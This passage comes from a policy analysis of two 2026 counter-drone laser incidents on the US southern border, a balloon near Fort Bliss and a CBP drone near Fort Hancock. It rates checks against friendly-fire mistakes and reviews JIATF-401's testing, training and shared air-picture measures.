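A team from outside the unit that fired should recover the debris. If it falls in Mexico, US forces could ask their Mexican partners to look for it. The team should also be free to report that it found nothing, so that a target isn't automatically counted as a hostile drone when its debris is missing.

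The military already has to formally notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The military could also send a notice to other agencies and local drone clubs with the time, place and a description of the object, so owners of missing drones could come forward.

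Crews should report near misses too. If they recognize nine out of ten balloons just before firing, there will be nine near misses for every mistaken shot, and each can show how the error began. NASA runs a confidential system for such reports in civil aviation. Counter-drone crews would need similar protection, because few soldiers will report almost shooting down a friendly drone if doing so could end their careers.

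### The checks against the two cases

These ratings are inferences from incomplete facts. They assume that the first object was a balloon, that CBP gave no notice of its drone, and that people carried out each check properly. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Extra time before firing | Balloon near Fort Bliss | CBP drone near Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and training with balloons and unannounced friendly drones | None | Might have stopped it | Might have stopped it |
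| Shared flight list with confirmation | None | Would not have | Would have stopped it |
| Common air picture | Seconds | Might have | Might have |
| Agreed firing zones and hours | None | Might have | Would have stopped it |
| Positive sign of a drone | 20 seconds or more | Would have stopped it | Would not have |
| Two independent sensors | Seconds | Might have | Would not have |
| Second person who judges before seeing the label | 10 seconds | Might have | Would not have |
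| "Unknown" kept separate from "hostile" | Seconds | Might have | Might have |
| Call to a named officer at CBP | About a minute | Would not have | Would have stopped it |
| Jamming first | Half a minute or more | Might have | Might have |
| Manual abort with the beam on | None | Would not have | Might have |
| Records, debris recovery and error reports | None | Would not have | Might have |

It is optimistic to assume that people would have followed the flight list procedure, since CBP's failure to give notice was part of the problem. The list would have worked only if CBP's pilots had been unable or unwilling to take off without a confirmation. A call from the soldiers is a useful backup because it would not have depended on CBP remembering to tell them.

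Firing zones might have prevented the first shot. If the FAA and the Pentagon had banned firing near El Paso's airport until they completed their review, CBP would not have used the laser there that day. But the ban would not have helped the crew identify a balloon, so the same crew could still have shot at one later in a permitted zone.

The rating for records and reports depends on how quickly the first shot could be reviewed. The shots were about two weeks apart, so a review could have prevented the second only if reviewers had finished within that time and examined how crews learned about friendly flights, as well as the problem with balloons.

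If an agency could make only two checks before a shot, it would do well to look for positive evidence that the target is a drone and to call other agencies. The first check guards against the balloon mistake and the second against the CBP mistake. A crew with enough warning can do both at the same time.

### What the government has adopted

No public document shows that the April agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon covers target identification. A spokesperson for Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the counter-drone task force that Ross directs, told DefenseScoop that the agreement's framework would apply "from the start" to any counter-drone system in the United States. If the framework leaves out target identification, that gap could also affect later weapons.

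Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) summarizes the agreement more fully. It lists advance approval under defined conditions, rules for communication between agencies, and "shared situational awareness", which could include the positions of friendly drones. But it describes these measures as protection for civil aviation, and several of its details do not appear in the FAA's announcement, so it is weak evidence that the agreement fixes the Fort Hancock problem.

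The agencies made a more relevant promise after the second shot, when they said in a joint statement that they would work on "increased cooperation and communication to prevent such incidents" (quoted in Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*). They have not published a procedure for CBP to announce its flights or for soldiers to ask about an unknown drone, though one may exist, since such procedures are often kept from the public.

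#### The shared picture of the border

JIATF-401's most promising measure is the shared air picture. In June 2026 Ross said the task force had surveyed all 1,954 miles of the southern border to decide where to place sensors, and planned to connect the sensors to a common command system. He said it had allocated more than $20 million in counter-drone equipment to this work over the previous four months. That total is roughly $10,000 a mile and little more than the price of one laser weapon, so the network presumably relies heavily on equipment that agencies already had.

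Ross spoke of sharing information between agencies that work side by side, which was missing at Fort Hancock. He did not say whether CBP's drones would report their own positions. If the system shares only what sensors detect, soldiers may be able to track a CBP drone earlier and more accurately but still not know whose it is.

In August, officials were also trying to extend this work beyond the border by setting up a national counter-drone surveillance network, according to Vincent's *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (2026).

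#### Test standards

JIATF-401 adopted common test guidelines in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026) reported that a summary of the guidelines called for baseline criteria and repeatable tests to avoid scattered data of uneven quality. The task force later released the full unclassified version, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations* (2026). Neither the reported summary nor the release announcement mentions balloons, friendly drones or a limit on false alarms.

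The Army first applied the standards at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026 that assessed more than 20 systems. Scher (2026), in *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*, writes that a ground team collected instrument data and soldiers gave feedback. The exercise also included a trial of a common screen for controlling different counter-drone systems. Standard tests and data shared between agencies would make error rates much easier to compare, but Scher doesn't report any error rates.

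The task force has said more about varying the hostile drones in its tests than about adding harmless objects. In an earlier exercise, Operation Clear Horizon, special forces flew drones controlled by radio, mobile phone networks, satellite navigation and optical fibre. A task force official told Janes in July that more varied target drones give better test results. Varying the drones should reduce missed threats, and testers could easily launch foil balloons on the same day to check for false alarms.

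JIATF-401 also runs an online marketplace where agencies can buy counter-drone equipment. Ross said the task force gives a product its badge if tests show that it does exactly what its maker claims. Under the rule he described, a product could earn the badge without being tested on balloons if its maker claimed nothing about them. Buyers could prevent this by requiring makers to state a false-alarm rate for balloons.

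#### Training and guidance

Fortune (2026) reports that in late 2025 Congress let more police agencies bring down drones if they are properly trained. JIATF-401 provides instructors for the FBI's national counter-drone training centre, which teaches state and local police. DVIDS's *JIATF-401 Strengthens Counter-UAS Partnership Through Training* lists night-time detection, "layered airspace awareness" and coordinated ways of stopping drones among the subjects taught. Airspace awareness could well include friendly drones, but the announcement does not mention them, balloons or a pass mark. The training it describes is also for police, whereas soldiers fired the laser shots of August 2026.

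The task force published a counter-drone handbook in July. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026) describes it as an introduction to the subject rather than military doctrine. The handbook may help people understand the problem, but a laser crew would still need orders specifying which checks to complete before firing.

The border task force said in a statement published by DVIDS, the military's media service, that it judged the August drones hostile by how they were being used. This is the clearest public sign of a stricter rule, one that would require crews to have evidence of hostile use before they fire. Under that rule, a missing flight notice would no longer be enough, which could have prevented the shot at the CBP drone. But the task force wrote the statement after the shots, and it has not published the evidence or said whether crews had to meet that standard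 beforehand.
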